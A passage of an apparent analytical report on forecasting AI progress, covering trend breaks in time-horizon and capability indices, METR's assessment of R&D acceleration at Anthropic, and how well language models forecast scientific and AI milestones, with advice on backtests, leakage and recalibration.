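(d/σ) × √(n(n² − 1)/12).

| Quarters since the break | Date known, no jump possible | Jump possible | Jump possible, errors of 4 points |
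|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 14.3 | 6.5 | 3.2 |

When this figure is 2, forecasters have an even chance of reaching the usual threshold of two standard errors. For that chance, they need about four results if the scatter is 2 points and six if it is 4 points. The larger scatter is plausible because models also differ from the trend for reasons other than measurement error. By the time forecasters have four to six results, the index is 8 to 12 points above the old trend.

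Forecasters usually don't know the date of a break, and if they test every possible date, they will often find an apparent break in pure noise. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated in 1993 that searching the middle 70% of a long series for a break should raise the threshold for detecting one from two standard errors to about three. The higher threshold delays detection by one or two quarters, and publication delays add more. Forecasters therefore need a way to allow for breaks before they can demonstrate them.

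### How much history to use

The simplest way to allow for a change of pace is to fit the trend only to recent data. METR's January 2026 update gave three doubling times for the 50% time horizon, depending on the start date of the data. The table applies each doubling time to the 320-minute horizon METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|
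| Since 2019 | 197 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

The choice of window changes the forecast by a factor of almost five, far more than the measurement error in the starting point does. Early evidence for the faster trend was also thin. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, notes that METR's original report mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024 but had only six data points to support it. The post predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

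So far the shortest window has given the most accurate forecast. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. For that date, the 131-day trend gives 24 hours and the 89-day trend gives 48. METR's November figure of about a work week is closer to the 89-day trend, although Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

One success does not make the shortest window the best rule. The economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed that forecasters who know exactly when a break happened should often still use some data from before it. Older data pull the estimate towards the old growth rate, but they also average out noise. With n results from after the break and m from before it, the mean squared error of the estimated growth rate is

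(mδ/(m + n))² + σ²/(m + n),

where δ is the change in the growth rate and σ is the standard deviation of a single quarter's growth. Suppose growth rose from half a doubling a quarter to a whole one, a single quarter's growth varies by 0.8 doublings, and four quarters have passed. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error in doublings a quarter.

| Quarters used from before the suspected break | Error if growth doubled | Error if nothing changed |
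|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

After a real break, the best window still includes two quarters from before it. Discarding all the older data barely reduces the error if growth did double, and doubles the error if it didn't. Discarding it helps much more after a bigger break. If growth had tripled, the error would be 0.78 using all sixteen quarters and 0.40 using only the last four.

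### Mixing trends instead of averaging them

A forecaster who can't choose between METR's three trends can give each a probability instead of averaging them into one trend. Suppose each trend gets a probability of one third, and the horizon a year ahead has a standard deviation of half a doubling around whichever trend is right. Averaging the three growth rates would give 2.9 doublings a year and a forecast horizon of 40 hours a year ahead.

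| Horizon one year later | One averaged trend | Mixture of three trends |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 hours | 2% | 19% |
| 20 to 80 hours | 95% | 58% |
| Over 80 hours | 2% | 22% |

The averaged trend gives 80 hours only a 2% chance, even though the forecaster gives a one-third chance to a trend that passes it. Widening the averaged forecast until its variance matches the mixture's would correct most of this, raising the 2% to 17%. But only the mixture lets the forecaster calculate how to update on new data. If the horizon is at 22 hours after six months, exactly on the 89-day trend, the probability of that trend rises from 33% to 67%, and that of the 197-day trend falls to 5%. A forecaster with a single averaged trend has to decide from scratch whether to keep it.

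(Anyone who does want one trend should average the growth rates. Averaging the doubling times gives 139 days and a horizon of only 33 hours.)

### Corrections for breaks that may not have happened

Michael Clements and David Hendry, who studied why economic forecasts fail, analysed the intercept correction, a remedy that forecasters had long used informally. It adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. If the last result was 5 points above the fitted trend, the forecaster raises the next forecast by 5 points.

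Correcting a forecast by the latest error also adds that error's noise to the forecast. If s is a lasting shift in level and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the expected squared error is s² + σ² with no correction, 2σ² with a full correction, and s²/4 + 1.25σ² with a half correction.

| True shift | No correction | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00σ² | 1.25σ² | 2.00σ² |
| Equal to σ | 2.00σ² | 1.50σ² | 2.00σ² |
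| Twice σ | 5.00σ² | 2.25σ² | 2.00σ² |

Making half the correction guards against a sudden change and adds only 25% to the squared error if nothing has changed. Forecasters who extrapolate from the latest record instead of the fitted line are making a full correction, often without noticing. This corrects only the starting point, so if the growth rate has changed, the forecast falls behind again by the next quarter.

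Bayesian change-point models deal with the growth rate itself. The forecaster gives a probability to a break at each possible date and updates those probabilities as results come in. With one possible date and two known growth rates, the rule is

odds after = odds before × exp(nδ(g − M)/σ²),

where g is the average growth observed since that date, and M is halfway between the old and new rates.

In the earlier example, growth may have risen from half a doubling a quarter to a whole one. A forecaster who started with a 10% probability of a break would have raised it to only 20% after four quarters averaging one doubling, exactly what a break would produce. The forecast for the next year would rise from 2 doublings to 2.4, far short of the 4 that a break would bring. If growth had instead stayed at half a doubling, the probability would have fallen to 5%, and the forecast horizon would be about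 7% too long. A change-point model therefore adds little error when the pace is steady, but it reacts slowly when the data are noisy and the prior is low. A forecaster who started from 50% would reach 69% after the four quarters of faster growth. With so few results, the probability depends heavily on the prior, so forecasters should state their prior.

### The faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI dates a faster trend in the ECI to April 2024. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration more formally. It fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of capability and compared each curve's predictions with data that had been held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Testing on unseen data is a good safeguard because a more flexible curve always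 fits the data used to draw it at least as well as a simpler one does.

Epoch AI's scores fit that explanation. Among models without extended reasoning, the best ECI score rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, or about 9.5 points a year. Cotra put the recent growth of the best score among all models at 15.5 points a year. The intervals around these scores are several points wide, so the comparison is only suggestive.

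The blogger gleech suggests that apparent gains in 2025 were an unknown mixture of real ability, test questions leaking into training data, training aimed at particular tests, and cheating. Gleech's very rough guess is that real general ability accounts for a fifth of the gains. A share that low would matter greatly to anyone interested in how useful the models are. But it would create a false break in the trend only if the share had changed, for instance because companies began to train harder on benchmark-like tasks in 2024.

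In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another blogger splits the ECI record by company and finds that the 2024 break came from OpenAI. The slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled around the introduction of reasoning models, and for a while its models were the frontier. Anthropic's trend didn't change until late 2025, when its slope also doubled. So two companies each sped up once, a year or more apart, rather than the frontier doubling its speed twice.

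Revenue is a simpler example of how a total can accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the annual growth rate of leading companies' combined revenue at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If OpenAI grew at a constant 3.5-fold and Anthropic at a constant tenfold from their end-of-2024 revenues of $5.5 billion and $0.9 billion, their total would grow 4.4-fold in the first year, 5.6-fold in the second and 7.2-fold in the third. Forecasting the companies separately keeps a forecaster from mistaking this acceleration in the total for a break in the trend. It also shows which assumption to question, because the whole acceleration depends on Anthropic continuing to grow tenfold a year.

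### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of a recent break is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, drawing on benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

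The main public evidence is the AECI, which METR estimates has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval does not include uncertainty from the choice of method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests this lower figure may arise because the AECI understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

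The speed-up multiple depends on the old growth rate as well as the new one, so if Anthropic's earlier growth was 20% faster than METR estimated, the multiple falls from 1.9 to 1.6. METR lists an unusually slow early period among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration, along with the AECI's focus on tasks that are easy to check. METR might also be underestimating the acceleration if some growth rates have risen further in recent months or if the AECI doesn't capture real-world effects. A multiple of 1.4 seems a safer starting point for forecasting industry-wide records, since the recent trend already includes OpenAI's earlier speed-up.

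METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Those causes could include nostalgebraist's alternative explanation, that Anthropic expanded its reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a late expansion of reasoning training would give Anthropic one lasting increase in speed, while AI assistance could keep increasing the speed as models improve. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it is not confident in its current view.

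Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors copy it, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His reason is plausible, but the removals leave forecasters with a wide-ranging estimate and a judgement they must largely take on trust. METR took no payment for the work, so its judgement deserves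 more weight than Anthropic's own would.

### What public models showed

An outsider could have detected much of the acceleration, though probably not before the autumn. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's break is visible in the ordinary ECI, which covers only models that outsiders can test. It was hard, however, to distinguish a change of slope from the jump at Mythos Preview. Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. He doubted that explanation but considered it defensible until METR added the unreleased models.

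dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried to separate the two by redrawing METR's chart. A line with a jump at Mythos fits well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. If the slope changes ten weeks after Mythos became available inside Anthropic, to allow time for the model to affect research, the figure is 1.69. So a jump explains part of the 1.9 but not all of it. These fits include unreleased models and have very few points, and dprkay warns that the whole pattern could still be noise.

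Anthropic's own publications moved in the same direction over the autumn.

| Source | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Public risk report, August | Significant, but less than 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, November | 1.9 |

The Opus figure comes from Zvi and the Haiku figure from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), which says METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year. An outsider who used 1.7 instead of 1.9 would have forecast about 26 points, a difference of less than one doubling of the time horizon. dprkay also notes that two of the unreleased models share dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is equivalent to three weeks' progress.

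A statement that a threshold has not been reached can leave out how close the figure is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the August wording in the public version of Anthropic's risk report put the effect of AI on the company's research at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but still called it plausible that the company had passed 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A forecasting question about whether the factor had reached 2 would have resolved "no" based on Anthropic's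 public statement, and a forecaster who treated that answer as a measurement would have underestimated the pace.

Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers were less useful. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from before the Mythos announcement, estimated that AI sped up research engineering by a factor of 1.4 at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 a few months later. Kwa (2026) inferred in July that each researcher's output had more than doubled, based on Anthropic's report that it was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with his conclusion. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without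 AI. METR treats those self-ratings as very weak evidence. Writing code faster also doesn't speed up experiments that have to wait for computing power, so none of these numbers can be converted directly into a slope.

About a year after the break, the combined public evidence for it was roughly as strong as one would expect from the calculation above. Some well-informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

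### Real tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that forecasters are looking at the wrong data. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models succeed at tasks that their own staff assign. The longest tasks that the models complete 80% of the time take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusts upward for unclear or impossible requests. Converting ECI scores into METR time horizons gives estimates 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

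Those ratios weaken a forecast of growth less than they seem to. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the relevant field might work up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave about a threefold gap at OpenAI. Even the full factor of 33 is only five doublings, which would take about 20 months at one doubling every four months. If the factor stayed constant, the real-work horizon would double as often as METR's and reach each length that much later.

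Naam also makes a stronger claim, that the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. If that continues, a sudden change in the pace of benchmark progress may not be matched by a similar change in useful work, and forecasts of automated research that extend the benchmark trend will be too early.

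The evidence of slower growth covers four months at one company, OpenAI, and METR's trend predicts only about one doubling in that time. A shift in the tasks staff assign could hide that doubling. Staff tend to give a better model harder and vaguer tasks, so its success rate on tasks of a given length can stay level while its ability grows. OpenAI would have to give old and new models the same sample of tasks to check whether this happened. Until it does, the slower growth is weak evidence against the acceleration.

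He does not deny that Anthropic's models began improving faster, but thinks the company was largely catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's on training compute, since companies can also spend more on researchers, data and experiments. Of the eleven researchers METR quoted, dprkay counted two who mentioned hiring, one of whom called it the biggest factor.

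### A scenario that assumed acceleration

Forecasters can also err by expecting a sudden change too soon. The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, described AI systems speeding up AI research until they surpassed humans during 2027. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario's progress would take about 18 months.

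The total combines very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The boost that AI gave to research was behind schedule, mostly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting size. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph, which contained an error. The total also depends on the method of averaging. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

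In July 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate to about 75% of the scenario's pace, based on a preliminary analysis. If that figure covers the whole period since April 2025, and 65% was right for 2025, then progress in the first half of 2026 ran at nearly 90% of the scenario's pace. The higher estimate could reflect an acceleration or data about 2025 that arrived after the first grading, and the published update doesn't separate the two.

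AI 2027 assumed a fast starting trend as well as later acceleration, so progress can double its pace and still trail the scenario. Being behind its schedule is therefore not evidence that no break occurred. The grading mainly tests the starting trend, because the scenario placed the largest acceleration in 2027. AI Futures Project calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

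## Forecasts by language models trained on earlier data

A language model can miss changes of pace that happen after its training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in 2026, for example, but its training cutoff is August 2025.

### Missing facts and an outdated pace

Suppose a model's training data end a year before somebody asks it to forecast the longest time horizon one year ahead. Horizons have been doubling every four months, but the model's data suggest that they double every seven months. Horizons actually double six times in the two years from the cutoff to the target date.

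| How the model forecasts | Growth since the cutoff (doublings) | Forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the old record as current | 1.7 | 20 |
| Extrapolates across the missing year | 3.4 | 6 |
| Looks up the current record, keeps the old pace | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Looks up the current record and the current pace | 6.0 | 1 |

Looking up one number removes most of the error in this example, but a factor of 2.4 remains because the model uses an outdated pace of progress. To correct the pace, the model needs at least two recent values with their dates, and it has to give them more weight than the longer history in its training data.

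A model may also fail to search for changes made after its training. One trained before May 2026 is unlikely to search for a corrected version of FrontierMath, and could easily use a score on the old version as its baseline. Searching in several steps helps, because an early result may mention the correction.

A language model that lacks relevant facts can forecast worse than if it always answered 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built on language models at the investment firm Bridgewater. In August 2025 the researchers ran it on live prediction markets, 64 of which closed within days. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

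### Dating scientific advances

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of this problem, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They collected 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI, and turned them into 17,429 questions. The questions covered whether an advance would happen by a certain date, which method would achieve it and, in 2,755 cases, the month in which it would become public. Six models answered without search. The table shows each model's errors on results published after its cutoff.

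| Model | Training cutoff | Median error (months late) | Mean error (months late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 26 | 35.9 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | December 2023 | 4 | 4.9 |
| GPT-OSS | June 2024 | 12 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 10 | 15.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 13 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 6.5 | 9.5 |

All six models' forecasts tended to be late, and the delay does not shrink steadily with a later training cutoff. The models faced different sets of events, so the table does not isolate the effect of the cutoff. LLaMA 3.3 may have done best partly by luck. Wu and colleagues found that models' answers cluster on a few dates, and LLaMA's average answer, July 2025, fell within the period the study covered.

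The researchers also tested some models with web search on a sample of 500 events. They scored each predicted date as e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so a perfect answer scores 1. For events after its cutoff, GPT-5.4 scored 0.24 without search and 0.31 with search limited to material from before the cutoff. If all its errors were the same size, those scores would correspond to errors of about 14 and 12 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly improved, from 0.27 to 0.28. With unrestricted search, GPT-5.4 scored 0.75 and Claude 0.39, but by then the web contained the answers.

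Neither kind of search matches ordinary use, in which a model can search anything published up to today and nothing later. The experiment suggests that more old material does little to correct a model's estimate of how fast AI is progressing, but it doesn't show how much recent material would help.

The size of the delay is also doubtful, because the study includes only advances that had already happened. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that each of many advances has a constant chance of arriving each month, with a median wait of 24 months. A study done 12 months later would include only the 29% that had arrived, with a median wait of 5.5 months. The forecasts would appear about 18 months too late even though they were perfectly calibrated. The same bias makes early reviews favour fast forecasts.

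Wu and colleagues also asked the six models when the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday computer tasks, would reach 83%. The record in April 2026 was 79.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. But a question that resolves within about a month can only show that forecasts were too late, so this example has the same bias.

Comparing people and models on the same questions largely avoids the problem. On 100 AI-related events, people who read the same evidence as GPT-4o scored 0.65 on dates, against 0.54 for the model. They answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, against 52.5%. However, they took part after many of the events had happened. The researchers told them to skip any events they recognised, but the participants still knew how fast AI had progressed in the meantime, which GPT-4o did not.

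The models' confidence was unreliable too. They predicted whether an advance would happen with 45% to 53% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Their calibration error on these questions, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, was 16 to 31 percentage points. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had calibration errors of only 2 to 3 points on the multiple-choice questions about methods, so good calibration on one type of question did not carry over to the other.

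### Why backtests flatter language models

Waiting for forecasts to resolve is slow, so developers often use backtests, in which a model forecasts past events from what was known beforehand. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain how information about the outcomes leaks into these tests.

A question's inclusion in a test set can reveal its answer. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If that question appears in a test set in 2025 with a known answer, the answer must be no. For AI milestones, early resolution usually means yes. If a question about whether a milestone will be reached by 2030 has already resolved in 2026, the milestone has almost certainly been reached. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data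 set and 10% in another revealed their answers in this way.

Date-limited searches also leak later information. A search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. Even a correctly dated page can hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks the results. Searching for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 brings up the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the pandemic began.

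Stated training cutoffs are only approximate. GPT-4o has an official cutoff of October 2023, and it responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the meeting's date and place. That answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a visit. It is safer to treat a model's release date as its cutoff, provided the developer does not later add news to its system prompt.

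Questions written afterwards from news reports tend to be about things that happened. One data set includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask in advance. Simple classifiers that exploit such clues exceeded 80% accuracy on that data set's yes-or-no questions.

A backtest over a single period can also reward a lucky gamble. Each of the ten milestones has a 72% chance in a fast year and a 12% chance in a slow one, and the chance of a fast year is 30%, so an honest forecaster gives each milestone 30%. A gambler assumes the year will be slow and gives each 12%.

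| Expected Brier score | Slow year | Fast year | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecaster (30%) | 0.138 | 0.378 | 0.210 |
| Gambler (12%) | 0.106 | 0.562 | 0.242 |

The gambler is the worse forecaster but has the better expected score in seven years out of ten. Developers who compare many models and keep the winner may well select a gambler. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods and varying both the forecast date and the resolution date, so that one surprise cannot affect every period.

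### Controls in the AIA Forecaster report

Alur and colleagues took more care than most developers to measure leaks. They had a language model check search responses for information from after the forecast date, then reviewed 502 responses by hand. The checker caught 16 leaks, missed 9 and raised 65 false alarms. They estimate that 1.65% of all search results contained leaks. The share may be somewhat higher, since 9 of the 421 reviewed responses that the checker had passed (2.1%) contained leaks.

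Leaks in a small share of results can affect a large share of questions. If a system reads 50 results per question, 1.65% of results contain a leak, and leaks are independent, then 56% of questions will have at least one leak. In practice, leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would make that share smaller.

Alur and colleagues therefore checked how much the leaks mattered. Removing every flagged response changed the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags raised it to 0.1166. The leaks that the checker found seem to have had little effect, but these checks can't rule out an effect from leaks it missed. The live test avoids this problem because the outcomes did not exist yet. In that test, the system's score of 0.100 was slightly better than the market's 0.111, though 64 markets are too few to tell whether the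 system forecasts better than the market.

### The standing in autumn 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which takes half its questions from data series such as share prices and half from prediction platforms. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with a p-value of 0.41. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. The tests found no significant difference, but this does not show that there is none, so the institute describes parity as likely.

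The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they also worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

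A second objection is that forecasters may see the market's price on the prediction-platform questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score someone would get by repeating that price. On ForecastBench's index, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster | Index on prediction-platform questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, no price shown | 51.5 |
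| The same models, price shown | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI and the superforecasters came closest. The test models had no search, so their score of 51.5 understates what a full system can do without a price. AI milestones often have no active market, so a high score that depends on prices is little help there.

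Metaculus' results are similar to the institute's. Its professional forecasters still beat the bots in the spring 2026 season, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. In the summer results that Wilson reported, their lead was only 0.26 points a question, too small to tell the two sides apart. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other AIs second and fifth. The newsletter Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, cautions that such placings are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests. The evidence supports rough parity on the kinds of questions used on these platforms.

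### Everyday questions and rare jumps in AI progress

Those questions differ from the ones that matter most for AI milestones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted in April that the resolved questions were mostly short-term. Dominus found that half the prediction-platform questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders were already nearly sure of the answers.

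A system could also match the best human forecasters on average score and still be dangerously wrong about sudden advances. Suppose one question in fifty concerns such an advance with a true chance of 20%, and the system gives it 2%. The expected extra penalty on that question is 0.18², or 0.032, which adds only 0.0006 to the average Brier score. For comparison, Alur and colleagues' system led the superforecasters by 0.0034 on one version of ForecastBench, more than five times that amount.

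There is a reasonable case that forecasting skill transfers. Telling the Future argues that AI systems' main advantage is how quickly they can research historical base rates and analyse details, and that judgement matters less than its author used to think. That advantage should help with ordinary delays and revisions, but it seems less useful after a structural break, because the base rates then describe a process that has changed.

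There is little direct evidence on whether the models' forecasting skill transfers to other kinds of question, and what exists is discouraging but old. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year before the post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which matter for joint forecasts of AI milestones. The experts the blog consulted expected gradual improvement but still ranked the systems below top superforecasters.

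### Errors that different models share

Averaging several forecasts removes the errors that differ between them and leaves the errors they share. If independent runs of one system have variance v around their own mean, the expected Brier score of an average of k runs is

shared error + v/k,

where the shared error includes the unavoidable uncertainty about the outcome. Alur and colleagues report 0.1182 for a single run and 0.1140 for the mean of ten. That implies v = 0.0042/0.9 = 0.0047, so even an unlimited number of runs would only reach about 0.1135. Ten runs already achieve nine-tenths of the possible gain.

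Using models from different companies should help more, but only if their errors differ. In Wu and colleagues' study, models from four developers all tended to give late dates, so averaging their forecasts would still tend to give late dates. The bias towards past events explains some of this agreement, and although the models were late on average, they may not have been late on the same questions.

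The study's forecasts for future dates are also similar. In April 2026 the record on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, was 56.8% without tools. For October 2026, four of the six models forecast 62% or 63%, and the other two forecast 59% and 68%. This agreement could come from shared evidence as easily as from a shared mistake. It doesn't show careful reasoning, since DeepSeek R1 forecast a record of 64% for April 2027 and 62% for October 2027, even though a record cannot fall.

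Different models can make the same errors when they rely on the same sources. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench correlated above 0.95 with the market price. Averaging such forecasts mostly reproduces the price and any error in it. Similar answers from five models should therefore count as far fewer than five independent opinions.

### A procedure for using language models

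No study has yet tested a full procedure for forecasting AI milestones with language models, but the findings above suggest four steps.

The user can first give the model a dated brief on current capabilities. For each milestone, the brief should state today's date, the current record, the version of the test and the set-up. It should also include at least two earlier values with their dates, so that the model can calculate the recent pace, and list strong models that nobody has tested yet. The user can ask the question with and without the brief to see how much the forecast depends on it. A mistake in the brief will affect every model that reads it, so the forecast should also include some runs in which the models do their own research.

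The user should set a cutoff date for retrieval and log it, along with all queries, pages and access times. For a live forecast, the cutoff is the moment of forecasting, and the user can later check the log to see whether a wrong forecast came from a missing fact or bad reasoning. A backtest needs copies of pages saved before the forecast date and should cover only events after the model's release. It should also exclude any question for which one answer would certainly be known by the test date but another might not be.

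The third step is to recalibrate, using only recent questions of the same kind. A common method, Platt scaling, multiplies a forecast's log-odds by a constant. Alur and colleagues use √3 because they find that language models' forecasts are too close to 50%. This turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%, and it improved their system's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. When they instead estimated the correction from an older set of questions, the score improved only to 0.1104.

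The same correction would make forecasts worse where models are already overconfident, as they were about scientific advances. If only half of a model's 80% forecasts come true, changing them to 92% raises the expected Brier score from 0.34 to 0.42. When few recent questions are available, a constant close to 1 is safer. Forecasters also shouldn't subtract the study's median delay from a model's dates, because they don't know how much of that delay came from the choice of events.

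The user should publicly register forecasts before the outcomes occur, recording the date, the exact model version, and the instructions and brief given to the model. Scoring should cover every registered question and count milestones not yet reached as evidence. The user should compare the forecasts with a simple trend extrapolation and, where one exists, the market price at the time. Each new model version needs its own record because its training cutoff and errors may differ from the old version's.
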